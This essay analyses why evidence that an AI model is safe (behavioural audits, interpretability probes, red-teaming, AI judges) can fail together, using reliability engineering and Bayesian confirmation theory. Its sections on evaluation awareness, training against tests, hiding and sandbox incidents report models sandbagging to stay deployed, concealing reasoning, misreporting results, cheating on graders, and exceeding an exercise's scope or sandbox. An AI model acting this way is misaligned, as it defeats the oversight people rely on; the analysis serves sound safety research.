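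The experiment covered only one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, one of the most experienced still made several mistakes that others had made. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of misstating what it had done. A vote among versions could still be more reliable than a single program, but by less than the engineers had calculated.

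N-version programming was never common outside safety-critical work, because each extra version costs about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect them to differ than there was with the students' programs.

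### Why separate work does not give separate errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the programmers. For each input, they consider the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. This share measures how difficult the input is. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on a random input is

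*p*² + *σ*²

where *p* is the average failure rate and *σ*² is the variance of the difficulty from one input to another. The failures are independent only if *σ*² is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands on tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If somebody picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands on tails half the time, but both land on tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but their results are correlated because both depend on the condition.

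Assuming independence overstates the benefit of voting much more when failures are rare. In one invented example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Every programmer handles 99% of the inputs correctly, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programmers to fail. A vote among five versions reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than a hundred thousandfold if failures were independent. To bring the rate below one in a billion, engineers would need 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. If there are also inputs that most programmers get wrong, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below a certain level, and adding versions can even raise it, because the wrong answer wins more reliably on those inputs.

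The same reasoning applies to AI tests, with dangerous systems in place of inputs. Suppose that 90% of dangerous systems are easy to catch, so that each test passes only 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each test passes 41%. Each test still passes 5% of dangerous systems overall. Even if the tests err independently on each system, 1.7% of dangerous systems pass both, a correlation of about 0.3. The AI investigator's uneven results in *AuditBench* showed that model organisms differ in difficulty.

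This means that a developer can't establish conditional independence by keeping the testing teams apart. Establishing it would take a large reference set that includes hard cases. To show with 95% confidence that two tests together miss no more than 0.25% of dangerous systems, a developer would have to run both on 1,197 dangerous systems without both tests missing the same one, and *AuditBench* has only 56. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the informal arguments for independence are also too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

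Improving two tests can also make their remaining errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions with more similar faults. Developers who tune a probe and an audit on the same collection of organisms should expect a similar trade-off.

### Safety arguments with two legs

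A safety case can support one claim with two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. The case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain did this for the software in its main protection system. A typical pair is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification and a long series of tests without a failure.

Bloomfield and Littlewood ask how much the second leg is worth. Each leg depends on an assumption, such as that the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose that each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that a leg whose assumption is true justifies 90% confidence in the claim. If we cautiously count the claim as false whenever the assumption is, one leg gives 81% confidence. In one of their examples, two legs give at least

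0.9 × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the chance that both assumptions are false. With *r* at 1%, which is what multiplying the two chances would give, confidence rises to 89.1%. At 5% it rises only to 85.5%. At 10%, the assumptions always fail together and the second leg adds nothing. (Confidence can't exceed 90% in this example, because they give no extra credit for two sound legs.)

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the higher values of *r* to be more realistic. An engineer who learns that one assumption is false has reason to think that nobody understands the system very well, and therefore has reason to doubt the other assumption too.

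Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, also model how the evidence changes an expert's belief in the assumptions behind a safety argument. The claim is that a safety system fails fewer than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. One leg of the argument is a proof, which depends on a correct specification, and the other is testing, which depends on a correct oracle, meaning whatever the testers use to decide whether an output is right. In one fairly ordinary example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim. The two together reduce it to 4.5%, though multiplying the doubts would suggest 1.4%.

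In another example, good news makes things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The test results and the proof each support the claim on their own. But an expert who already has the test results and then learns about the proof ends up with almost 90 times as much doubt about the claim as before.

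The expert began almost certain that the specification was correct but thought that very few programs are perfect, so a proof against a correct specification would succeed less than 1% of the time. Littlewood and Wright also assume, to be cautious, that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof is therefore much more likely if the specification is wrong, and the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the proof. The expert also believes that whoever got the specification wrong probably got the oracle wrong too, which would make the 10,006 clean tests worthless as evidence.

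Littlewood and Wright found this example by numerical search and concede that some of its values look unrealistic. They take no position on whether real experts judging real systems would ever be in this situation. They also looked for the reverse case, in which clean tests reduce the confidence gained from a supportive proof, but couldn't find one.

The example is still a useful warning for AI developers, whose tools are less mature than mathematical proof. If a new interpretability tool finds no hidden goals in a model, when hardly anybody expected a clean result from any model of that kind, the tool is the first thing to doubt. If the red team relied on the same idea of what a hidden goal looks like, its clean result becomes more doubtful too.

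### Does varied evidence confirm more?

Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of the question. The variety-of-evidence thesis is that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than evidence of one kind does. Most scientists would probably think this obvious.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive report with probability *a*, whatever the truth. A scientist has received one positive report and can get a second from the same instrument or from a different, independent one. If the second report is positive too, the different instrument gives more support only when

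1 − 2(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) > 0

A positive report from a second instrument can support a hypothesis less than another positive report from the first. This happens when the instruments are probably useless and a useless one seldom gives a positive report. Suppose a hypothesis starts with even odds and each instrument has a 20% chance of working. A working instrument always reports correctly whether the hypothesis is true, while a useless one gives a positive report 20% of the time regardless. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 88%, but one from each of two instruments raises it only to 84%. A useless instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works, and a scientist who switches instruments loses that evidence. If each instrument instead has an 80% chance of working, there is less to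 learn about the instrument, and using two raises the probability to 99.8%, compared with 99.0% for one.

The result depends on how a useless instrument behaves. Bovens and Hartmann assume it reports at random, as if tossing a new coin each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead assumes systematic bias, where an unreliable source always leans the same way. A second report from the same source then adds nothing. In the example with both values at 20%, two reports from one source now give 69%, while two independent sources still give 84%. The thesis therefore holds when the choice is between fully shared and fully independent sources, but Claveau found that it fails again once sources can be partly independent.

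Systematic bias seems the better assumption for most AI tests. A probe that doesn't respond to the kind of deception a model engages in will keep missing that deception, however many times the developer runs the test. The exception that Bovens and Hartmann found is therefore a poor reason to repeat one test instead of adding another.

Evidence can also vary in which consequences of a hypothesis it checks. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier separate this kind of variety from the independence of the sources' reliability. They find that fully independent reliability always helps compared with fully shared reliability, but checking different consequences does not always help, even if the sources are probably reliable.

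Suppose a single source is 90% likely to be reliable and, if it isn't, is equally likely to be biased in either direction. It checks consequences that each hold 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Starting from even odds, two positive reports about the same consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis to 84%. Two positive reports about different consequences raise it only to 72%. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences hold only 9% of the time, so a source that reports both is more likely to be biased than one that reports the same consequence twice. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis that more varied evidence gives stronger support is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

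This exception could matter for a developer who copies the doctors and sets very strict tests. If only 40% of honest models pass each of two tests, and the errors are independent, only 16% pass both. Two passes would then be unusual even for an honest model, so a fault that affects both tests becomes a more plausible explanation. Tests with fully independent reliability would help, since Claveau and Grenier found that these always give more support than tests with fully shared reliability, but this isn't guaranteed when reliability is only partly independent.

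### When agreement is too good

Gunn and colleagues show that this suspicion grows as more results agree. Their example is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out the person they saw commit a crime. They estimate from experiments that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But a parade can be biased, for example because the suspect looks different from the others. They assume that witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

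Suppose that 1% of identity parades are biased and that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is about 94%. If ten do, it falls to about 59%. The probability never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Witnesses at a fair parade often fail to recognise even a guilty suspect, so ten in a row would pick one only about once in 700 times, compared with about one time in three at a biased parade. Gunn and colleagues point out that an ancient Jewish court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them found guilty, and that their model gives this rule a statistical basis.

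The same can happen with tests of an AI system. Suppose that in 1% of evaluations, a fault makes every test pass, whether or not the system is safe. In the other 99%, the tests are independent, and each passes 80% of safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones. The table shows how much passing every test lowers the odds that the system is dangerous.

| Tests, all passed | Odds of danger divided by, with no shared fault | Odds of danger divided by, with a 1% chance of a shared fault |
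|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 256 | 52 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 51 |
| 6 | 17 million | 27 |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 12 |

If a fault could be producing the passes, an unbroken run is the strongest evidence of safety at two or three passes. Ten passes are slightly weaker evidence than one, because a safe system would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time, which makes a fault a plausible explanation.

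Unanimity is suspicious only if sound tests would often disagree. If each test passed 99% of safe systems, ten passes in a row would be normal and would still divide the odds that the system is unsafe by about 90. A developer therefore needs to know how often safe systems fail each test before interpreting a perfect record. The same applies to a single test with many results. A probe that flags 1% of an honest agent's turns should flag about ten in every 1,000. If the turns are independent, the chance of it flagging none of the 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, so a probe that flags none is probably broken or disconnected.

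Gunn and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one, as the Jewish court did. A developer can check the tests more directly by running them on a model known to be flawed. If that model also passes them all, the tests are at fault.

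## Shared causes that can make every test wrong together

The 1% chance of a shared fault in the last example was an assumption. Intensive care doctors know that sedation is a main source of shared error and which signs it distorts. AI developers have at least six possible sources to consider, and nobody has measured how often most of them make a whole set of tests wrong. But there is some evidence for each, and developers can work out which tests each would corrupt and what a safety case could still rest on.

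### A model that recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test. Flaws in a simulated computer or information in its training text can reveal that it is being tested. Cam (2026) argues in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that models learn about specific tests and oversight methods from their training text, but says the argument still relies heavily on intuition.

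Some models can identify who is testing them. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR in its written reasoning and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged opportunities to misbehave. It took covert actions anyway, and deliberately underperformed to stay deployed.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count the transcripts in which a model speculates that it is being tested, but this misses cases where the model recognises the test and doesn't mention it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that can find those cases. It trains one network to describe a model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The reconstruction fails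 unless the description carries information about the activations, but the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example in which an early version of the model talked, over many simulated months, with a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a test, yet the tool described the model's internal state as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

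Anthropic also scores how often such awareness affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't linked to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

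These percentages don't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would have been in real use. The main criticism from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The effect can go either way. Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action because of that belief or in spite of it, which would make the model look worse than it is.

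Other measurements also disagree about whether models behave better or worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from production, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for. If that were the usual pattern, evaluation awareness would mostly cause false alarms. But in peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less, while its predecessor's cheating barely changed (from 57% to 53% of runs). Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The experiment was a couple of days' work on very few tasks, but it is an example of the effect a developer should fear.

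Discarding the affected transcripts would not solve the problem, because it would probably remove most of the scenarios that matter. A staged chance to steal the model's own weights is probably easier to recognise as a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet. The remaining transcripts would then set a tighter limit on the rate of misbehaviour in routine tasks than in dangerous ones. The loss of sample size matters less. If an audit produces 2,100 transcripts without misbehaviour and the developer discards 43% of them, the upper limit on the overall rate rises only from 0.14% to 0.25%.

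Evaluation awareness makes behavioural tests unreliable, along with any red-teaming that relies on staged scenarios. It also makes interpretability less reliable, because a probe for deception has nothing to detect if the model is honest during the test. But interpretability can also reveal the awareness itself, while behavioural tests and red-teaming can reveal it only when the model mentions it. A safety case could still rely on monitored real use, provided the model doesn't mistake that for a test.

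### Training against the tests

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate versions of a model have the same flaw, and a probe detects 18 of those 20. If the developer discards the 18, only 2 of the remaining 82 versions are flawed, so the probe has been useful. But the probe misses both of those. If the developer runs it again before deployment and cites the clean result in the safety case, they are counting the same evidence twice.

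Training can do more damage than selection because it changes the model. If training penalises whatever a probe flags, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them in a way the probe doesn't detect. Either change would improve the probe's readings. The second would be like filtering NSE, a marker of brain injury, out of a patient's blood, which would improve the test result without treating the injury.

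Developers can train against a test by accident. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the code that calculates rewards had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning cases for Claude Mythos Preview. The model could learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, regardless of what it then does. Anthropic was unsure of the size of the effect. It also found cases in which the model considered how an evaluator would score its work without writing this down, and at least one involved deliberate concealment. There is no evidence that the accident caused the concealment, but both are reasons to doubt that written reasoning is a candid record.

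Models often think about scoring during training. Anthropic found that at the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the instructions didn't mention one. At the end of training, it referred to a grader in about 5% of episodes in the tasks meant to improve its alignment. Anthropic considers the second result more worrying, since a model that knows when its alignment is being graded may undermine the grading.

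Removing the visible signs of a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a small training run intended to reduce scheming. The team removed all the training examples in which the model showed evaluation awareness, but the awareness still rose during training. If the model had instead stopped mentioning tests, nobody could have told from the transcripts alone whether it had stopped noticing them or had only stopped talking about them.

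Leaked test material can also distort results, in a direction that depends on the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have spread to papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Leaked answers make a model look more capable, which would cause a false alarm in a safety case that argues the model is too weak to do harm. If scenarios from an honesty test leaked, the model could look safer than it is.

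All three kinds of evidence can lose their independence, because a developer can train on the failures from an audit, penalise an internal readout, or patch each attack that a red team finds. These are also sensible ways to improve a model, and OpenAI found that training on tests built from real incidents did make its model safer in use. But the developer can't then cite the improved score on the same test as independent evidence of success. After training had rewarded Mythos 5.1 for some forms of cheating on computer tasks, Anthropic measured the problem with new tasks unlike those in training, and the model still cheated in around 15% of attempts. Only evidence from tests like these, which have had no influence on the model, would remain in the safety case.

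### Judges that make the same mistakes

An audit with thousands of transcripts needs AI models to read them. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, using Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it trained without safeguards to create the scenarios. Mythos 5 also judged the results. If Mythos 5 doesn't recognise some behaviour as harmful, it may fail both to create scenarios that would provoke that behaviour and to flag it when it occurs.

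Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

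In the set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Goel and colleagues (2025), whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer who uses a rival's model as a judge may therefore gain less independence as both companies' models improve.

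Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others' answers. A judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked a correct answer as wrong whenever it would have answered differently.

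Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. One way to express this is the effective number of independent judges,

*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The table shows three recent results.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
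| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | About 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.8 independent ones (1/0.36). In the study with nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

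The studies differ on how much a mixed panel helps, but their results are compatible. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But a correlation of 0.34 is still high, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, so panels are worth using, as long as evaluators don't count 21 matching votes as 21 independent pieces of evidence.

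The judges in these studies assessed things like exam answers, chatbot replies and product listings. Judges' errors could be more or less correlated on alignment audits than in these studies. The closest measurement from an audit is of favouritism. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and found it slightly more lenient, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that another instance of Claude had written them. That is reassuring about favouritism, but a judge with the same blind spots as the model it grades will still overlook the resulting mistakes, even without knowing who made them.

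Related judges can corrupt any evidence that an AI model has to interpret, which now includes much of the interpretability work. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the alignment assessment. Related judges can't corrupt what people check themselves, or facts that need no interpretation, such as whether a file still exists after the model promised not to delete it.

### A model that can hide

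A model could recognise every test without trying to deceive anyone. The danger is greater if it also has something to hide and the skill to hide it, because the same skill would work against an audit, a red team and a monitor.

Developers test whether a model can evade monitoring by asking it to try. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, an agent has to complete a long assignment and a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing side tasks undetected and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These results are evidence only of ability, since the model was following instructions.

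In one small case, a model also misled a reader without being asked to. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating, the automatic grader flagged some of its solutions. Fable's account of them was so plausible that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader. A second look at the code showed that the numbers Fable claimed to use differed slightly from the ones it had actually used, but by enough to matter. An auditor reading a report on a month of research may not have anything so easy to check.

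In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic considers a model that decides it can't risk getting caught, and so hides by either doing nothing harmful or acting only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months after release. Audits, red-teaming and monitored use would then all give clean results, and running more of them wouldn't help. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, largely because it judged them too poor at concealment. But an outside reviewer, quoted in *where we are on evaluation awareness*, rated the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

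Capability tests offer only limited protection, because a model could deliberately underperform on them as well. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a grader model look for signs of this in 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and none scored above 1 out of 10. This is good evidence against clumsy underperformance, but a model that made believable mistakes would get the same score.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. All three depend largely on what a model does or writes, so a model that successfully hides misalignment could pass all of them. Interpretability would be less affected if a model can't control its activations as well as its words, but nobody has established that this is true of a model that is trying to control its activations.

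If the developer can learn nothing from the model's behaviour, the record of how it was trained becomes more important, but Anthropic expects some kinds of misalignment to leave no sign in the later stages of training data. A model might retain a harmful tendency from its initial training, generalise badly from examples that each look harmless, or deliberately produce harmless-looking data. The safety case would then have to rely mainly on restrictions that work regardless of the model's goals, such as denying it access to the systems it could damage.

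### Dangers that nobody looks for

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as essentially the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Somebody has to choose the input and decide what the right thing is. If the behavioural testers, the interpretability team and the red team all work from the same list of dangers, they will all miss any danger not on it. Some of Knight and Leveson's programmers shared an oversight of this kind.

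The UK AI Security Institute came across one such danger while testing how good Claude Mythos 5 was at hacking. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The failure was common enough, at about one run in five, that an alignment test that included this situation would probably have found it within a dozen runs.

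Anthropic has since added tests of this kind and listed seven possible blind spots in its audit. They include very long tasks, groups of cooperating agents, languages other than English, and tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox. In its review of the draft, Mythos 5 pointed out that the list left out other gaps Anthropic knew about, such as thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that it couldn't feasibly run enough sessions to characterise behaviours that rare.

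A list can also become outdated as models improve. Anthropic had used older models to check its computer-use training tasks for ways to cheat, but they couldn't find some of them. Mythos 5.1 found more, and Anthropic later judged that about half of the tasks either rewarded cheating or made it easy. When Anthropic gave its models tasks that needed a password they didn't have, every model tried to guess one every time.

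Red-teamers can look beyond their brief, and a tool that describes activations in open-ended language can reveal something nobody asked about, so both are somewhat less likely to miss an unanticipated danger than a fixed test or a probe for one named concept. But a red team usually has an agreed scope, and somebody has to recognise an odd description as a sign of danger. A safety case with this problem may still be sound for the dangers it names, but the developer would have to narrow its top claim to those dangers.

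### One company that builds, tests and decides

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, so the company that trained the model also chose the scenarios, set the thresholds, decided which odd results to investigate and approved the release. These choices can all err in the same direction even if everyone is honest. A team that expects a model to be safe, and has a launch date, may look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one.

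Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic doesn't say in advance what result would count as crossing a risk threshold: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks the decisions are usually good and agrees with most of those for Mythos 5.2, but disputes the judgement that the model stays below one of the autonomy thresholds. Without a number fixed beforehand, an outsider can't tell whether the decision shaped how the company read the evidence.

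Outside testers help only to the extent that their information doesn't come from the developer. METR (2026) assessed the ability of Mythos 5.1 to do AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests, but relied primarily on material that included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An error in Anthropic's scores could therefore have carried over into METR's conclusion. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this under the heading "Note on independence".

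Outsiders find things that a company misses, as the UK institute's experience shows. In one of thousands of trials, another Anthropic partner noticed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have seen. The partner then searched its older results and found that the previous model had done the same.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a more thorough arrangement, in which staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire work inside OpenAI under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Embedded assessors can check raw data themselves, which should make them more accurate, but they also use the company's tools and talk to its staff, which may make their errors more like the company's. The same few organisations also assess several developers, so a gap in their methods could affect the whole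 industry.

A single organisation can bias all three kinds of evidence. Excluding the results it could have biased leaves only those that outsiders obtained without relying on its data or choices, and there are currently few of these.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about the methods that are supposed to make models safe in the first place. They take seven alignment techniques and judge whether each would be likely to fail under seven conditions:

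- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a weaker model.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the methods that use one to control another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
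- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the preferred ones | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
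| Learning from AI feedback | An AI model gives the ratings, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
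| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training are the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. They share five failure conditions, so using all three would provide much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only failure condition they share is bad generalisation. Every technique except Scientist AI can fail that way.

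These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be. Yes-or-no entries also can't show how likely a condition is, or whether a technique would fail slightly or completely.

Dung and Mai deliberately leave out safety tests, so their result doesn't directly show that these tests share failures. An alignment technique fails when it produces a dangerous model, while a test fails when it passes one. Cost matters to whether a technique fails but has little effect on whether a completed test is accurate, though it may determine which tests a developer runs.

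Other conditions carry over to testing more easily. A model that becomes deceptive early could hide problems from the tests, and collusion could include a judge that knowingly covers for a related model. If good work is hard to distinguish from bad, a human or AI judge will struggle in an audit just as it did in training. A model that generalises badly may behave well in a test but not in use.

The most important shared cause may be overlap between the techniques used to train a model and the tests used to check it. If AI feedback trained a model to be convincing when it should have been honest, and a similar AI judge then audits the model, the weakness that caused the flaw also keeps the judge from detecting it. Training also tends to remove the flaws that developers can see, so the dangerous models that reach the final tests are likely to be harder to detect than dangerous models in general.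 A miss rate measured on models that are easier to detect would be too low for them.

### How independent is interpretability?

In Dung and Mai's table, representation engineering fails under fewer conditions than the feedback-based techniques, which supports using interpretability alongside behavioural tests. But interpretability results are only partly independent of behaviour, because people need behavioural evidence to build the tools and decide where to apply them.

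If researchers label a probe's training examples according to what the model said or what they told it to do, any error in those labels passes into the probe. Researchers then check their tools on models with planted flaws, and they usually confirm that those flaws are present by watching how the models behave.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the labels by training their tool to reconstruct activations. But both of the tool's networks start as copies of the model under test, so a tendency to describe certain things misleadingly could in principle carry over to them. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods, but a developer shouldn't treat the tool as independent of the model.

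For the interpretability analysis in the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic mostly used an early version of the model and examined transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged. An analysis limited to flagged transcripts can't catch anything the monitoring missed. If the monitoring misses 10% of the dangerous transcripts, the two methods together miss at least 10%, however good the interpretability tool is. The scores that cheema discusses avoid this limit because they come from a review of every audit transcript, but the audit still has to provoke the behaviour.

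Readouts can add information even about flagged transcripts. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 claimed that its new strategy "wins decisively" in test runs. A careful reader could tell this was false because the model had no means of running code. The readout indicated that the model knew it was inventing the result, which is evidence of dishonesty and not just confusion. However, a Claude model led this analysis and grouped the findings before people reviewed the groups, so errors shared between judges could also affect the interpretability evidence.

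Developers now use interpretability only after another test has flagged a problem, and the evaluator that ran that test also interprets the results. They could make interpretability more independent by applying it to ordinary, unflagged use and having people or an unrelated model read the results.

The table rates how badly each cause could affect each kind of evidence. The ratings are judgements based on the mechanisms above, because nobody has measured these effects across all three kinds of evidence on the same models.

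| Shared cause | Behavioural | Interpretability | Red-team | What a safety case could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Severe | Partial: readouts come from the same tests but can reveal the awareness | Severe in staged scenarios, less so for attacks on separate safeguards | Monitored real use |
| Training or selecting against the tests | Severe if results influenced the model | Severe if readouts influenced the model | Severe if the developer only patched the attacks found | Tests that never influenced the model |
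| Related AI judges | Severe where AI scores the transcripts | Severe where AI interprets the readouts | Partial: some attacks have an obvious outcome | Human review and mechanical checks |
| Ability to hide | Severe | Unknown, probably partial | Severe for the model's own goals, less so for misuse by people | Restrictions on what the model can reach |
| Shared threat model | Severe | Severe for probes, partial for open-ended tools | Partial: depends on the agreed scope | A narrower claim about named dangers |
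| One organisation in control | Partial to severe | Partial to severe, since few outsiders have access | Partial if outsiders choose the attacks | Results outsiders obtained from their own data |

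## Waiting periods and the removal of confounders

Doctors deal with leftover sedatives, the shared cause that worries them most, mainly by waiting for the drugs to clear from the body. Waiting doesn't help AI developers with evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test today will recognise it just as well next month. But the doctors' 72-hour wait has other benefits, and a developer can get some of them.

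### What the 72 hours achieve

During the wait, sedatives wear off, the patient's condition declares itself, and some tests reach the time at which they are accurate.

| What the wait does for doctors | What happens if a developer only waits | What the developer could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs wear off | The model still recognises tests | Remove the clues, or suppress the recognition |
| The condition declares itself | Fixed weights stay the same | Observe more use, including very long tasks |
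| Tests become accurate | The same test gives the same result, apart from chance | Search for longer, or build a test that suits the new model |

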